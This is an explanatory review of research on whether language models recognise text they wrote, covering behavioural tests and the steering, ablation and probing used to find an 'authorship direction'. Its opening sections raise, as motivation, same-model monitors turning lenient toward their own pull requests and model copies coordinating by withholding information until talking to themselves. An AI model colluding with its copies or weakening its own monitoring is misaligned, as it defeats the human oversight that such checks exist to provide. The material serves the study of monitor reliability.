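# Internal representations of self-authorship in language models

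## What it means for a model to recognise its own text, and how its internals are read

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text written by a human or another model. Researchers test it by showing a model a text and asking who wrote it. They also search the numbers the model computes while reading for a signal that separates "I wrote this" from "I did not", then edit that signal to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot edit a model's internals through a company's interface.

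Self-recognition becomes a practical question with coding agents. An agent writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that a reviewer must approve before the change enters the shared code. The reviewer may well be the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write code and then review their own pull requests. If one copy of a model writes a change and a second copy reviews it, the two copies share every parameter and differ only in the text they are given. The question is whether the reviewer treats the change as its own work.

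A same-model monitor is a model that checks the actions or outputs of itself or of another copy of itself. Recognising its own text might make such a monitor lenient, or lead it to prefer its own outputs over others'. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) also raises the possibility that a model that recognises its own copies could in principle coordinate with them, for instance by withholding information until it is talking to itself.

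### Three grounds for calling a text one's own

Whether the reviewer recognises the change as its own depends on what "its own" means. The change might resemble what the model would write. It might appear in the model's own turn, the part of the transcript labelled as the assistant's. Or it might match what the model had been about to write a moment earlier. When a chatbot has just finished an ordinary reply, all three are true and nobody needs to distinguish them, but experimenters have to separate them.

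A text can resemble a model's own writing without any other sign that the model wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, a passage in the style of a chat assistant, including an offer of help and a disclaimer about having no personal opinions. The user quoted the passage and asked whether it sounded like something the model would say. The model answered that this was "highly likely" and pointed to the tone and language, even though the passage included a denial of having said the line in question. No label marked the passage as the assistant's, and the model had not just written it, so style was almost the only evidence available. The model's stated reason does not prove how it reached the answer. Resemblance is also weak evidence of origin, because other companies train their assistants in similar ways and get similar prose.

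A model can identify a text as its own because of where the text appears in a conversation, even if the model didn't write it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 short neutral descriptions without "I" or "you" and placed each one in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system's turn. They then asked the model who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered "you", meaning itself, with probability 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when the same text was in either of the other two.

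Strictly, those answers are authorship claims, not self-recognition. An authorship claim is a model's answer that it wrote a text, whether or not it did, and in this case it had not. Li and colleagues argue reasonably that these claims are still worth measuring because a deployed model's context is its only record of what it wrote, so it has to rely on the label. This argument holds for an agent reading back its own log, but less well for the reviewer of the pull request, who may see the change labelled as someone else's.

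The least familiar basis for a model to recognise its own text is a match with an earlier plan. "Plan" here means only a representation, computed in advance, of what is likely to come next. Lindsey (2026) isolated this basis in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but he wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's turn himself. Text that someone else places there is called a prefill. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it typically answered that this was an accident. In a second run, he added the internal pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations at a point before the answer, and the model accepted the word as intended. The two runs differed only in the model's internal state before the word appeared.

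A model's own words can also conflict with what it planned to say. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to describe haggis, then used the opening of its response to prefill its answer to a vaguer request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Although the opening was in the model's own style and appeared where its answer should begin, the model could report that someone had prefilled it. Researchers reserve the term "on-policy text" for text that the model reading it generated in the same context. The haggis opening doesn't qualify because the model generated it in response to a different request.

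If a developer opens a fresh conversation and pastes the model's change into the user's message, its position there suggests that the model didn't write it. The model reviewing the change also can't access the original plan, because the activations that held it belonged to another session. At most, it could work out again what it would have written for the same task. It can therefore judge only by how closely the change resembles its own writing. If the developer instead asks for the review in the conversation where the model wrote the change, position, plan and resemblance are all available as evidence. Experiments on turn labels are therefore much more informative about reviews in the same conversation than about reviews in a fresh one, and experiments on style don't show what happens when a label is also present.

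### Tokens, layers and turns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Between input and output the model keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is present at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,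 write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and h₀ is the initial encoding of the tokens. Unrolled, the activation at any layer is the initial encoding plus everything that all earlier layers have added.

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a signal written at layer 5 can still be there for layer 15 to read. An experimenter can write to the stream the same way, by adding a list of numbers to it. Attention also reaches back to earlier positions, so a trace of what the model was about to write can remain available after the text has appeared. The model would need such a trace to compare the text with its plan.

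Conversations reach the model as one long sequence of this kind. A chat template, a fixed format that each developer chooses, joins the messages and gives each a header naming its role. The system turn holds standing instructions, the user turn holds what the person or program addressing the model has written, and the assistant turn holds the model's replies. In Llama 3's format, a marker ends the user turn, a header containing the word "assistant" follows, and the model continues from there. These markers and headers are also tokens. The sequence doesn't record which tokens the model sampled and which ones someone else inserted after the assistant header. This is why prefills are possible, and why Li and colleagues could present their own sentences as the model's.

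A base model has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is the same network after further training as an assistant, as with Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-Instruct. G. and Lindsey point out that a base model is never exposed to the consequences of its own outputs during training, and so has no incentive to recognise them. Post-training usually adjusts only what the model produces in the assistant's turn, which sets the assistant apart from every other character in the dialogue. Running the same test on both models in a pair is an easy way to find out whether a signal arrived with post-training.

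### Directions, steering and ablation

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much interpretability work relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. An authorship direction is one along which activations differ between "I wrote this" and "I did not write this" cases.

Write the direction as a list of numbers v, as long as the activation h, and scale it to length 1, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The projection of h onto v is

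v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

a single number that tells how far the activation lies along the direction. If v is a good authorship direction, texts that the model takes for its own should have higher projections than other texts.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

Because v has length 1, v·v = 1, and the projection rises by exactly α. A negative α lowers it. Components at right angles to v don't change.

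Ablation removes the component along the direction:

h becomes h − (v·h)v

and the projection of the result is v·h − v·h = 0. (For a direction w of some other length, the amount to subtract is (w·h/‖w‖²)w, the form in which Barez and colleagues give it.)

For a two-dimensional example of steering and ablation, take h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto v is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6. Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is 0.

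Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so it keeps the differences between texts, while ablation sets every text's projection onto v to zero, which erases their differences along v. If the model's activations normally sit well to the positive side, setting the projection to zero also pushes them towards "not mine", and a drop in authorship claims could come from that push as much as from the lost information. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a text in the assistant's turn the values that the same text has in the user's turn, along the directions they edit.

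An experimenter also has to choose a layer, a set of token positions and a size for α. Even with the same v, editing activations at the tokens of the text being judged is a different experiment from editing them at the position where the model answers.

### What can be decoded and what the model uses

If a model's own texts and other texts have different projections, an observer can tell them apart from the activations, but this does not show that the model knows which are its own.

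The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable, but the rest of the network may not use it. Li and colleagues explain why in their analysis of turn labels. Let c be the part of the activation that depends on the content of a message, and u an offset that appears only when the message is in the model's own turn. A later part of the network that reads along some direction w receives w·(c + u) = w·c + w·u. If w is at right angles to u, then w·u = 0, and that part of the network receives the same number whether or not the message is in the model's own turn. Training a probe to detect the offset gives it a w that lines up with u, but the directions that later layers read along come from the network's own training and may not line up with u.

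Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found this gap in BERT, an earlier language model that learned by filling in missing words. A probe on BERT's last layer could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed that information by training a probe, projecting its direction out, and repeating until no linear probe could beat the more common answer by more than a percentage point. The removal did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words with the whole sentence in view, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

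A probe could read fine-grained part of speech about as well, at 89.5%, but removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. The procedure removed 585 directions, and losing that many would hurt any model. When Elazar and colleagues removed 585 random directions as a control, accuracy fell to 56.5%. Part of the damage was therefore general, but the large remainder seems to come from losing part of speech itself. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

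Causal edits can also mislead. Steering strongly enough along v may produce an answer through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise, so successful steering does not establish that the model normally relies on v. After steering Llama3-8b-Instruct into claiming and denying authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery therefore ablated the same direction to test whether the model actually used it. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. Elazar and colleagues suspected something similar about phrase boundaries, which BERT may have used in earlier layers. A model that lost every trace of a style signal could still correctly answer "I wrote this" because the header above the text reads "assistant".

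## Testing whether a model can tell its own text from others'

It makes sense to look for an authorship direction only in a model that can tell its own text from others'. Before editing any activations, an experimenter therefore has to show the model texts of known origin and count how often it attributes them correctly. Published results range from modest but reliable success to the "consistent failure in self-recognition" reported in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how experimenters asked the question and scored the answer.

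### Paired and individual presentation

In paired presentation, the model gets two texts, labelled 1 and 2, and must give the label of the one it wrote. In individual presentation, it gets one text and must answer yes or no to whether it wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery ran both versions on Llama3-8b-Instruct. They took the paired version from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who had used it to study self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to choose its own outputs over others'.

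An experimenter can compare the probabilities the model gives to each option instead of having it write an answer. In the paired test, Ackerman and Panickssery counted a trial as correct if the label of the model's own text had the higher probability. They showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models often favour one label whatever the texts contain. A model that always prefers "1" would score 100% if its own text always came first, but with both orders it scores 50%, which is chance.

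For single texts they compared two separate runs, one on the model's text and one on another author's text from the same source. The model was correct if

P("Yes" | own text) > P("Yes" | other author's text)

Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 4% after the model's own summary and 1% after a human's. The model would answer "No" both times, but this measure counts the comparison as a success because "Yes" is more probable after the model's own summary. The measure ignores the model's overall tendency to claim authorship. Chance is again 50%.

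Individual presentation is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. It is also closer to pull request review, where a model usually sees one change and no alternative by another author.

### Llama3-8b-Instruct against human writers

Ackerman and Panickssery used about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. For three, the model summarised articles or extracted information from them: CNN news stories, BBC stories (the XSUM dataset) and Wikipedia articles (DOLLY). For the fourth, SAD, it continued the opening of a human text from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act. In each case, a human had also produced a text from the same material.

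In the paired test, the model distinguished its own texts from human ones on all four datasets, and from other AI models' texts on every dataset except SAD. It succeeded surprisingly often, partly because its texts were longer. They were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones on CNN and XSUM, and 1.4 times as long on SAD. The longer its own text was relative to the human one, the more strongly the model tended to favour it on XSUM (correlation 0.21) and CNN (0.10), but on SAD the correlation was close to zero.

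The researchers then cut every text to the same number of characters, so the model could not use length, or whether a text had been truncated, to identify its source. The model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other AI models, except the base model, Llama3-8b, whose output sometimes degenerates. It could still tell its texts from human ones, though mostly less often than before. It improved on DOLLY, apparently because the human answers there had been longer and the difference in length had misled it.

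Length could be a confound or a piece of self-knowledge. Like the chat model, the base model wrote longer texts than the humans on CNN and XSUM, and its choices depended on length, but it took the longer text for someone else's. Only the chat model correctly took the longer text for its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that it had learned in post-training how long its answers tend to be. That would be knowledge about its own writing, but it would not help much in recognising a two-line bug fix.

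The table shows how accurately, in per cent, the model told its own texts from human ones when shown one text at a time. The last column comes from a repeat of the test in which the model saw neither the source material nor the instructions. QA is an extra dataset of answers to questions from the website Quora.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
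| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| QA | – | – | 62.3 |

The effects are real but small. On CNN, the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text in about 57% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 52.3% on DOLLY doesn't count as a success, since chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic, did better on DOLLY, the only dataset on which Ackerman and Panickssery report testing it.

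They included the base model to test a rival explanation, that a model trained on an enormous amount of human prose might answer "yes" to whatever looks unfamiliar. The base model was trained on the same prose, so on that account it should do as well as the chat model, but none of its scores differed reliably from chance. A base model may simply be bad at answering questions, although this one consistently misused length as a cue, so it did respond to differences between the texts. It also did little or no better at picking out the chat model's texts, so it didn't fail only because its own writing is hard to identify. Post-training is therefore the likely source of the ability, though it may partly have improved the skill of answering such questions.

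The last column shows how much the surrounding material matters. From the text alone, the model did well on SAD and QA, where texts run to around 400 tokens, but not on the short summaries. On XSUM, where each text is one sentence of 20 to 30 words, it scored reliably below chance, which means it detected a real difference between the two sets of sentences but attributed them to the wrong authors. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that, with the article in view, the model could also consider what it would have chosen to include, and that this overrode its judgement of the text's surface features. A model reviewing a pull request normally sees the task and the surrounding code, so the tests with context are the better guide to its behaviour.

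### Perplexity as a shortcut

A model might also pass these tests by noticing how predictable a text is. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token probability pᵢ before reading it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds the tokens in a text. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4. Models mostly generate tokens that they rate as probable, so their perplexity on their own text tends to be low. A model could therefore do well at identifying its own text by choosing the text with lower perplexity, without any knowledge of its own style.

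Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have distinguished the model's text from the human one in 99% of pairs on SAD, 80% on CNN, 64% on DOLLY and 54% on XSUM. But the model's choices barely followed perplexity. If it used this rule, the probability of choosing its own text would rise as that text's relative perplexity fell, producing a clear negative correlation. Against human texts, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.06. Across all comparisons, including those with other AI models, none exceeded 0.16 and most were positive. In most comparisons, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

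This is good evidence that Llama3-8b-Instruct was not using perplexity in the simplest way. The model may still have been responding to a few very surprising words, because perplexity averages over the whole text.

### Models that mostly answer "no"

Bai and colleagues tested ten larger and newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Each model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. The prompt contained the text and the question "Did you generate this text?", with no source material and no hint about how many of the texts were the model's own.

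Each model had written only a tenth of the texts it judged, so a model that always said it hadn't written the text would be right 90% of the time, which Bai and colleagues used as their baseline. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model did better than 90.0%.

Falling short of 90% sounds like failure, but it shows little about recognition. Let q be the share of texts that the model wrote, h the rate at which it answers "yes" to its own texts, and f the rate at which it answers "yes" to everyone else's. Then

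accuracy = q·h + (1 − q)(1 − f)

A model that answered "yes" to 3% of texts regardless of who wrote them would have no ability to recognise its own, whereas a model that answered "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 30% of others' would have some.

| Share of texts that are the model's own | Accuracy of the model that nearly always says "no" | Accuracy of the model with some ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 69.0% |
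| 50% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 12.4% | 61.0% |

With the mix of texts that Bai and colleagues used, the model with no ability scores almost 19 points higher than the other model. On a set made up mostly of its own texts, the same answers would give it a very low score. Balanced accuracy, the average of h and 1 − f, doesn't depend on the mix. It is 50% for the model with no ability and 65% for the other.

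Bai and colleagues saw that accuracy rewards constant denial, and so they also reported F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the rate h). All ten models scored below 30%. The second imaginary model would too. Out of 1,000 texts it would claim 60 of its own and 270 of others', and miss 40 of its own, so

F1 = 2·60 / (2·60 + 270 + 40) ≈ 28%

An F1 below 30% could therefore come from a model that recognizes its own text about as well as the best recognition Ackerman and Panickssery measured in Llama3-8b-Instruct. It could just as easily come from a model with no such ability, because a model that claimed every text as its own would score 18%. Telling these cases apart requires both h and f for each model.

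The experiment shows that models differ widely in how often they claim a text as their own. GPT-5, Grok 4 and the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost never did, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "yes" to the long texts, and it must be the model that scored 11.4% on them, since no model that usually answers "no" could score so low. Its result also makes it hard to conclude that longer texts make recognition worse. If its accuracy on short texts was close to 90%, its switch to mostly answering "yes" accounts for nearly 8 of the 10 points by which the average fell.

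GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". A model can follow this policy about when to answer "yes" whether or not it has evidence about who wrote the text. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models to avoid such claims. The study scored only the words "yes" and "no", so if a model's own texts raised the probability of "Yes" from 1% to 4%, the result would still look like plain denial.

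### When the other author is also a model

The second task in *Know Thyself?* is less affected by this problem, because the model had to name the author from a list of all ten candidates and couldn't default to answering "no". Across 10,000 judgements on each set of texts, accuracy was 10.3% on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for guessing. Only five models named themselves at least once on the short texts, and four did on the long ones. At least 94% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts.

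Some of these errors come from confusion about names rather than style, since a model that doesn't know its own name can recognise its writing and still pick the wrong item from the list. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that didn't exist yet. GLM-4.5 described itself as Claude half the time when asked who it was. But the other nine models always gave the right family when asked, so ignorance of names can't explain most of the result. Bai and colleagues found a likelier reason in the reasoning of four models, which often linked good writing with a few leading families and to that extent judged the quality of the text rather than who wrote it.

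Bai and colleagues see their findings as agreeing with *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), which used security-oriented tests. Both results are largely compatible with the one from Llama3-8b-Instruct, which also did badly at telling its texts from those of other AI models once lengths were equal. It could still tell its texts from human ones, but knowing how AI assistants write may be enough for that. If the model reviewing a pull request treats all assistant-like code as its own, any leniency toward its own code would extend to code from other companies' models, and a test against human writers alone would not reveal this.

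Another way to avoid the habit of answering "no" is to ask where a text has been altered. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, had another (or sometimes the same one) modify part of it, and asked the first to identify the modified part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above the random baseline but varied considerably with the pair of models. Longer stories made the task harder, probably because there were more places to search. A reader who wrote none of the story could also spot a sentence that doesn't fit its neighbours, so success would be evidence of self-recognition only if the model that wrote the story did better than one that had written neither part.

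Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) designed a task that partly separates a model's ability to tell two texts apart from its ability to know which one is its own. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) adopted the task in *AwarenessBench*, a benchmark of 15 cognitive abilities. The model continues the first 128 characters of a human text, then sees its continuation beside the original, with the two labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one subtask, it must say which entity it is. In the other, it sees a second pair of texts and must match each one to an entity.

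Only the identification subtask requires self-recognition. A model that sorted the two styles perfectly but could not tell which was its own would score 100% on matching and 50% on identification, or 75% overall if the two count equally. A combined score well above chance can therefore come entirely from matching.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. They report that only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 abilities, but 50 is the chance level on the self-recognition task. They credited people with 100% based on a pilot with only three participants, none of whom made errors. None of the models is newer than August 2025, so the results don't cover the models of 2026.

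### Controls for a behavioural test

A test meant to justify a search for an authorship direction should include these controls:

- Compare the model's texts with those of other AI assistants as well as with human texts. A human comparison can't separate "I wrote this" from "an assistant wrote this".
- Cut all texts to the same length, including the model's own.
- Show every pair in both orders. Where the answers are lettered options, vary which letter stands for the model, as Ackerman and Panickssery did when they collected activations.
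- Use equal numbers of the model's texts and others', and report the rate of "yes" answers for each group separately.
- Record answer probabilities wherever the model makes them available. If only written answers are available, tell the model that half the texts are its own, so that "no" is no longer the safe reply.
- Calculate how well perplexity alone would do, and check whether the model's choices follow it.
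- Run the test with and without the source material.
- Don't make the answer depend on the model knowing its product name.
- Give the same texts to the base model and to an unrelated model of similar ability. If the unrelated model can sort them equally well, the texts differ in a way that any capable reader can detect.
- Test on the material that the monitor will read. These experiments mostly used summaries, essays, stories and forum posts, and a short code change may carry much less of its author's style.

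## Building an authorship direction from contrasting texts

Llama3-8b-Instruct recognised its own texts often enough, at least against human writers, that Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the internal signal behind its answers. They recorded the model's activations as it judged its own texts and human ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Subtraction removes what the two sets of cases have in common but keeps every average difference between them, whether or not it has to do with authorship, so the choice of cases largely determines what the direction means.

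### Choosing the cases

The researchers started with 734 pairs from all four datasets, each made up of a text by the model and a human counterpart. The model had been shown one text at a time and asked to answer yes or no to whether it had written it. It had answered correctly and with high confidence for both texts in every pair.

For the recording, Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the yes/no question with one that had two lettered options. With the yes/no question, the model would have answered "Yes" for every text of its own and "No" for every human text, so the difference would have contained its preparation to say "Yes". In the new question, they told the model to consider how it would have written the summary or continuation, asked who it thought had written this one, and allowed only A or B as a reply. The wording of the options varied, for example "Me" against "Someone else", or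 "I wrote it" against "Another author wrote it". The answer that claimed authorship was A in some prompts and B in others, in balanced numbers. Option A always came first, because the model could otherwise get confused.

With the new question, the model was right only about 68% of the time, even though the texts had been chosen because it had judged them correctly before. Ackerman and Panickssery kept the 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly.

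If the model judged each text once, these figures imply that it attributed both texts to the same author in about 57% of the pairs, getting one right and one wrong. A model guessing at random would get both right in a quarter of the pairs, or about 184 of the 734. Some of the 290 are therefore probably lucky guesses, although the model's earlier correct answers on the same texts make luck a less likely explanation.

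### Recording and subtracting

Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the residual stream at every layer for the final ten tokens. They name different tokens as the position they used. In the results section it is the final token before the model's response, but in the comparison between datasets and the appendix's steering examples it is the second-to-last. In the prompt printed in the appendix, the final token is the marker that closes the assistant header, and the second-to-last is the word "assistant". Both come after the text, the question and the options, just before the model answers.

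At a given layer and position, let aᵢ be the activation for the model's own text in pair i and bᵢ the activation for the human text. The direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

d = (1/290) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

v = d/‖d‖

Both texts in a pair come from the same source material, so most of the topic information in the activations cancels out. The effect of the answer letter should cancel out too, because the model is about to answer "A" about as often for its own texts as for human ones. But Ackerman and Panickssery balanced the letters before they discarded the wrong answers. If the model favoured one letter more strongly for one kind of text, the letters in the 290 remaining pairs could no longer be balanced.

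### Removing the answer words

To take out any remaining preparation to say a particular word, they built a second direction, which they call a "nuisance" vector. They gave the model simple prompts that told it to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or a word such as "I" or "My" as opposed to "He" or "Someone". None of these prompts involved judging a text. They recorded the activation just before each answer, subtracted within each pair of opposite answers and scaled the result. At every layer they then subtracted from the authorship direction its projection onto the nuisance direction n:

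v′ = v − (v·n)n

The whole procedure fits into three numbers. Suppose the first tracks authorship, the second the readiness to say a word such as "I" or "Yes", and the third the topic of the article. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and none of them comes with a label.)

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over own texts | | (4, 6, 5) |
| Average over human texts | | (1, 2, 5) |
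| Difference | subtract | (3, 4, 0) |
| Scale to length 1 | divide by √(3² + 4²) = 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Remove the nuisance direction (0, 1, 0) | subtract 0.8 × (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| Rescale to length 1 | divide by 0.6 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Steer the state (−1, 2, 5) with α = 3 | add 3 × (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 5) |
| Ablate the state (−1, 2, 5) | subtract −1 × (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 5) |

Steering the same state along the uncleaned direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give (0.8, 4.4, 5). The number for answer words would rise by 2.4 and the number for authorship by only 1.8, so if the model then claimed the text, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. The last row also shows that ablation can push a state towards "mine". This state started on the "not mine" side, so setting its projection to zero moved it towards "mine".

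Ackerman and Panickssery scaled the direction before they removed the nuisance part, and they mention no rescaling afterwards. Without rescaling, the direction in the example is (0.6, 0, 0), so steering with α = 3 moves the state by 1.8 instead of 3. The ablation formula for directions of length 1 gives (−0.64, 2, 5), which leaves most of the component in place. The size of the effect in Llama3-8b-Instruct depends on how much the two directions overlap. An overlap of 0.3 would leave a length of 0.95, which is close enough to 1 to make little difference.

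Scaling to length 1 also discards the size of the original difference, so a multiplier of 4 can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a similar direction for whether a model believes it is being tested, and handles this problem by scaling the steering vector to the average length of the activations at each layer.

After the projection, the authorship direction still had some bias toward option A. Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model for the Roman numeral for one, with "V" as option A and "I" as option B. The model answered B, but switched to A when they added the direction. After testing further variants, they concluded that the bias was more toward the letter "A" than toward its place in the list. This bias was weaker than the authorship component, since a steered model still chose B when B was "The author is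 myself".

One possible cause is that they seem to have merged several contrasts into a single nuisance direction. If the second number now stands for letters and the third for pronouns, a merged direction would be about (0, 0.71, 0.71), and removing it from (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0.6, 0.4, −0.4). Half of the letter component remains, and the removal introduces a pronoun component. Removing each contrast separately would avoid this.

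Removing the pronoun contrast can also remove some of the signal the experimenter is looking for, because the model may represent "I wrote this" partly with whatever it uses to prepare the word "I".

### Reading the direction as words

The numbers in a direction don't explain what it stands for. Ackerman and Panickssery translated theirs into words with the tuned lens, a tool that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activation into token probabilities. The tuned lens makes earlier layers readable by training a small translation for each one, which predicts from the activation at that layer what the last layer's activation will be. The model's own output step then converts the prediction into tokens. For layer l,

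token scores = W(Aₗh + bₗ)

where Aₗ and bₗ are the trained translation and W stands for the output step. Feeding in a direction instead of an activation gives the tokens that the direction makes more likely.

The positive end of the authorship direction gave tokens including "my", "I" and "match", and the negative end gave "their", "different" and "other", which fits a signal about authorship. The pronouns are weaker evidence because the answer options also contained first-person words, and the nuisance step may not have removed them completely. "Match" and "different" are more interesting because neither appears in the options Ackerman and Panickssery list, and both would suit a comparison between the text and the model's own writing style. But these tokens are selected examples from a longer list, and the tuned lens shows only which words a direction points towards, not how later layers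 use it.

### Agreement between datasets

If the procedure finds something general, it should give similar directions for different kinds of text. Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the procedure for each dataset and compared the resulting directions by their cosine. For two directions v and w of length 1, the cosine is v·w, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

At layer 16, the directions from the three datasets of summaries and extracted information were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.90. Their similarity to the direction from SAD, where the model continues a human text, was much lower, at 0.49 to 0.51. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the gap to the different kind of text in SAD. They argue that the remaining similarity comes from the idea of self-recognition, because an average of the summary and continuation directions still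 decodes to many words about "self" and "other".

Activations don't spread evenly over a model's several thousand dimensions, which makes chance agreement between directions much more common. If they did, random directions would have cosines very close to 0, and 0.5 would be very high. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether open-weight models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. In one comparison at the answer position of a fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, the bound for 95% of random directions was 0.43, roughly what one would expect if the directions varied within only about 20 dimensions. That bound doesn't carry over directly to Llama3-8b-Instruct, but it makes 0.5 look like modest agreement. The cosines around 0.9 are much harder to get by chance, although they come from three similar tasks.

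### Evidence in the text, or the decision to claim it

By keeping only correct answers, Ackerman and Panickssery made the true author and the model's answer coincide in every case they used.

| | Model claims the text | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | kept | discarded |
| Human text | discarded | kept |

Suppose that reading its own text adds a vector t to the model's activation, and that being about to claim a text adds another vector c. The kept cases contrast the model's own texts that it claimed with human texts that it denied, so their difference is t + c, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two vectors. Including the discarded cases, which the model misjudged, could separate them. The difference between own texts that the model claimed and own texts that it denied would give c, and the difference between own texts and human texts that it claimed would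 give t. At 68% accuracy, about a third of the judgements were wrong, which would have left several hundred cases to use. These cases would be imperfect, because many wrong answers are probably near-ties in which both signals are weak.

c is probably a large part of the mixture, because the recording is made when the model is about to answer. Laubrock had the same difficulty. In his fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, the direction that separated AI from human news had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction along which the model's answers to chat messages varied. Other ways of estimating the two directions gave lower cosines, down to 0.28. Laubrock drew no conclusion from the comparison, partly because the last position in a model that answers correctly already carries its decision.

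An experimenter can also record activations on the tokens of the text itself. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so if the question comes after the text, these activations can't contain the model's answer to it. They may still contain differences that the model doesn't use when it answers, but they are a cleaner place to look for t.

The choice of token position can even determine whether a signal is found. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports directions built from 16 pairs of prompts in six models and read at the last token. In five models, tests were best separated from real use in the middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, the separation was near chance after the first few layers, and the researchers added a reading averaged over all prompt tokens. A null result at the last token may therefore only mean that the signal is at other tokens.

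### "Mine" or "sounds like an assistant"

Ackerman and Panickssery used human texts as the contrast because, when texts were equal in length, Llama3-8b-Instruct was much better at distinguishing its own texts from human texts than from other AI models' texts. This was a sensible way to get enough correct answers, but any difference between an AI assistant and a human writer can affect the resulting direction.

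The texts that project most strongly onto the direction suggest that it captured many of these differences. The five at the positive end include advice about regaining control of one's life, an appeal to protect the community by getting vaccinated, a chat about shopping at Chanel, and praise for donating socks. Those at the negative end include an irritable forum post telling someone to stop replying, a rant by someone exhausted by unreasonable people, and a paragraph on running AI workloads across mixed computing hardware. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the first group as "cheery and conversational" and the second as unpleasant or technically complex. They note that post-training would have taught the model to produce text like the first group and avoid text like the second.

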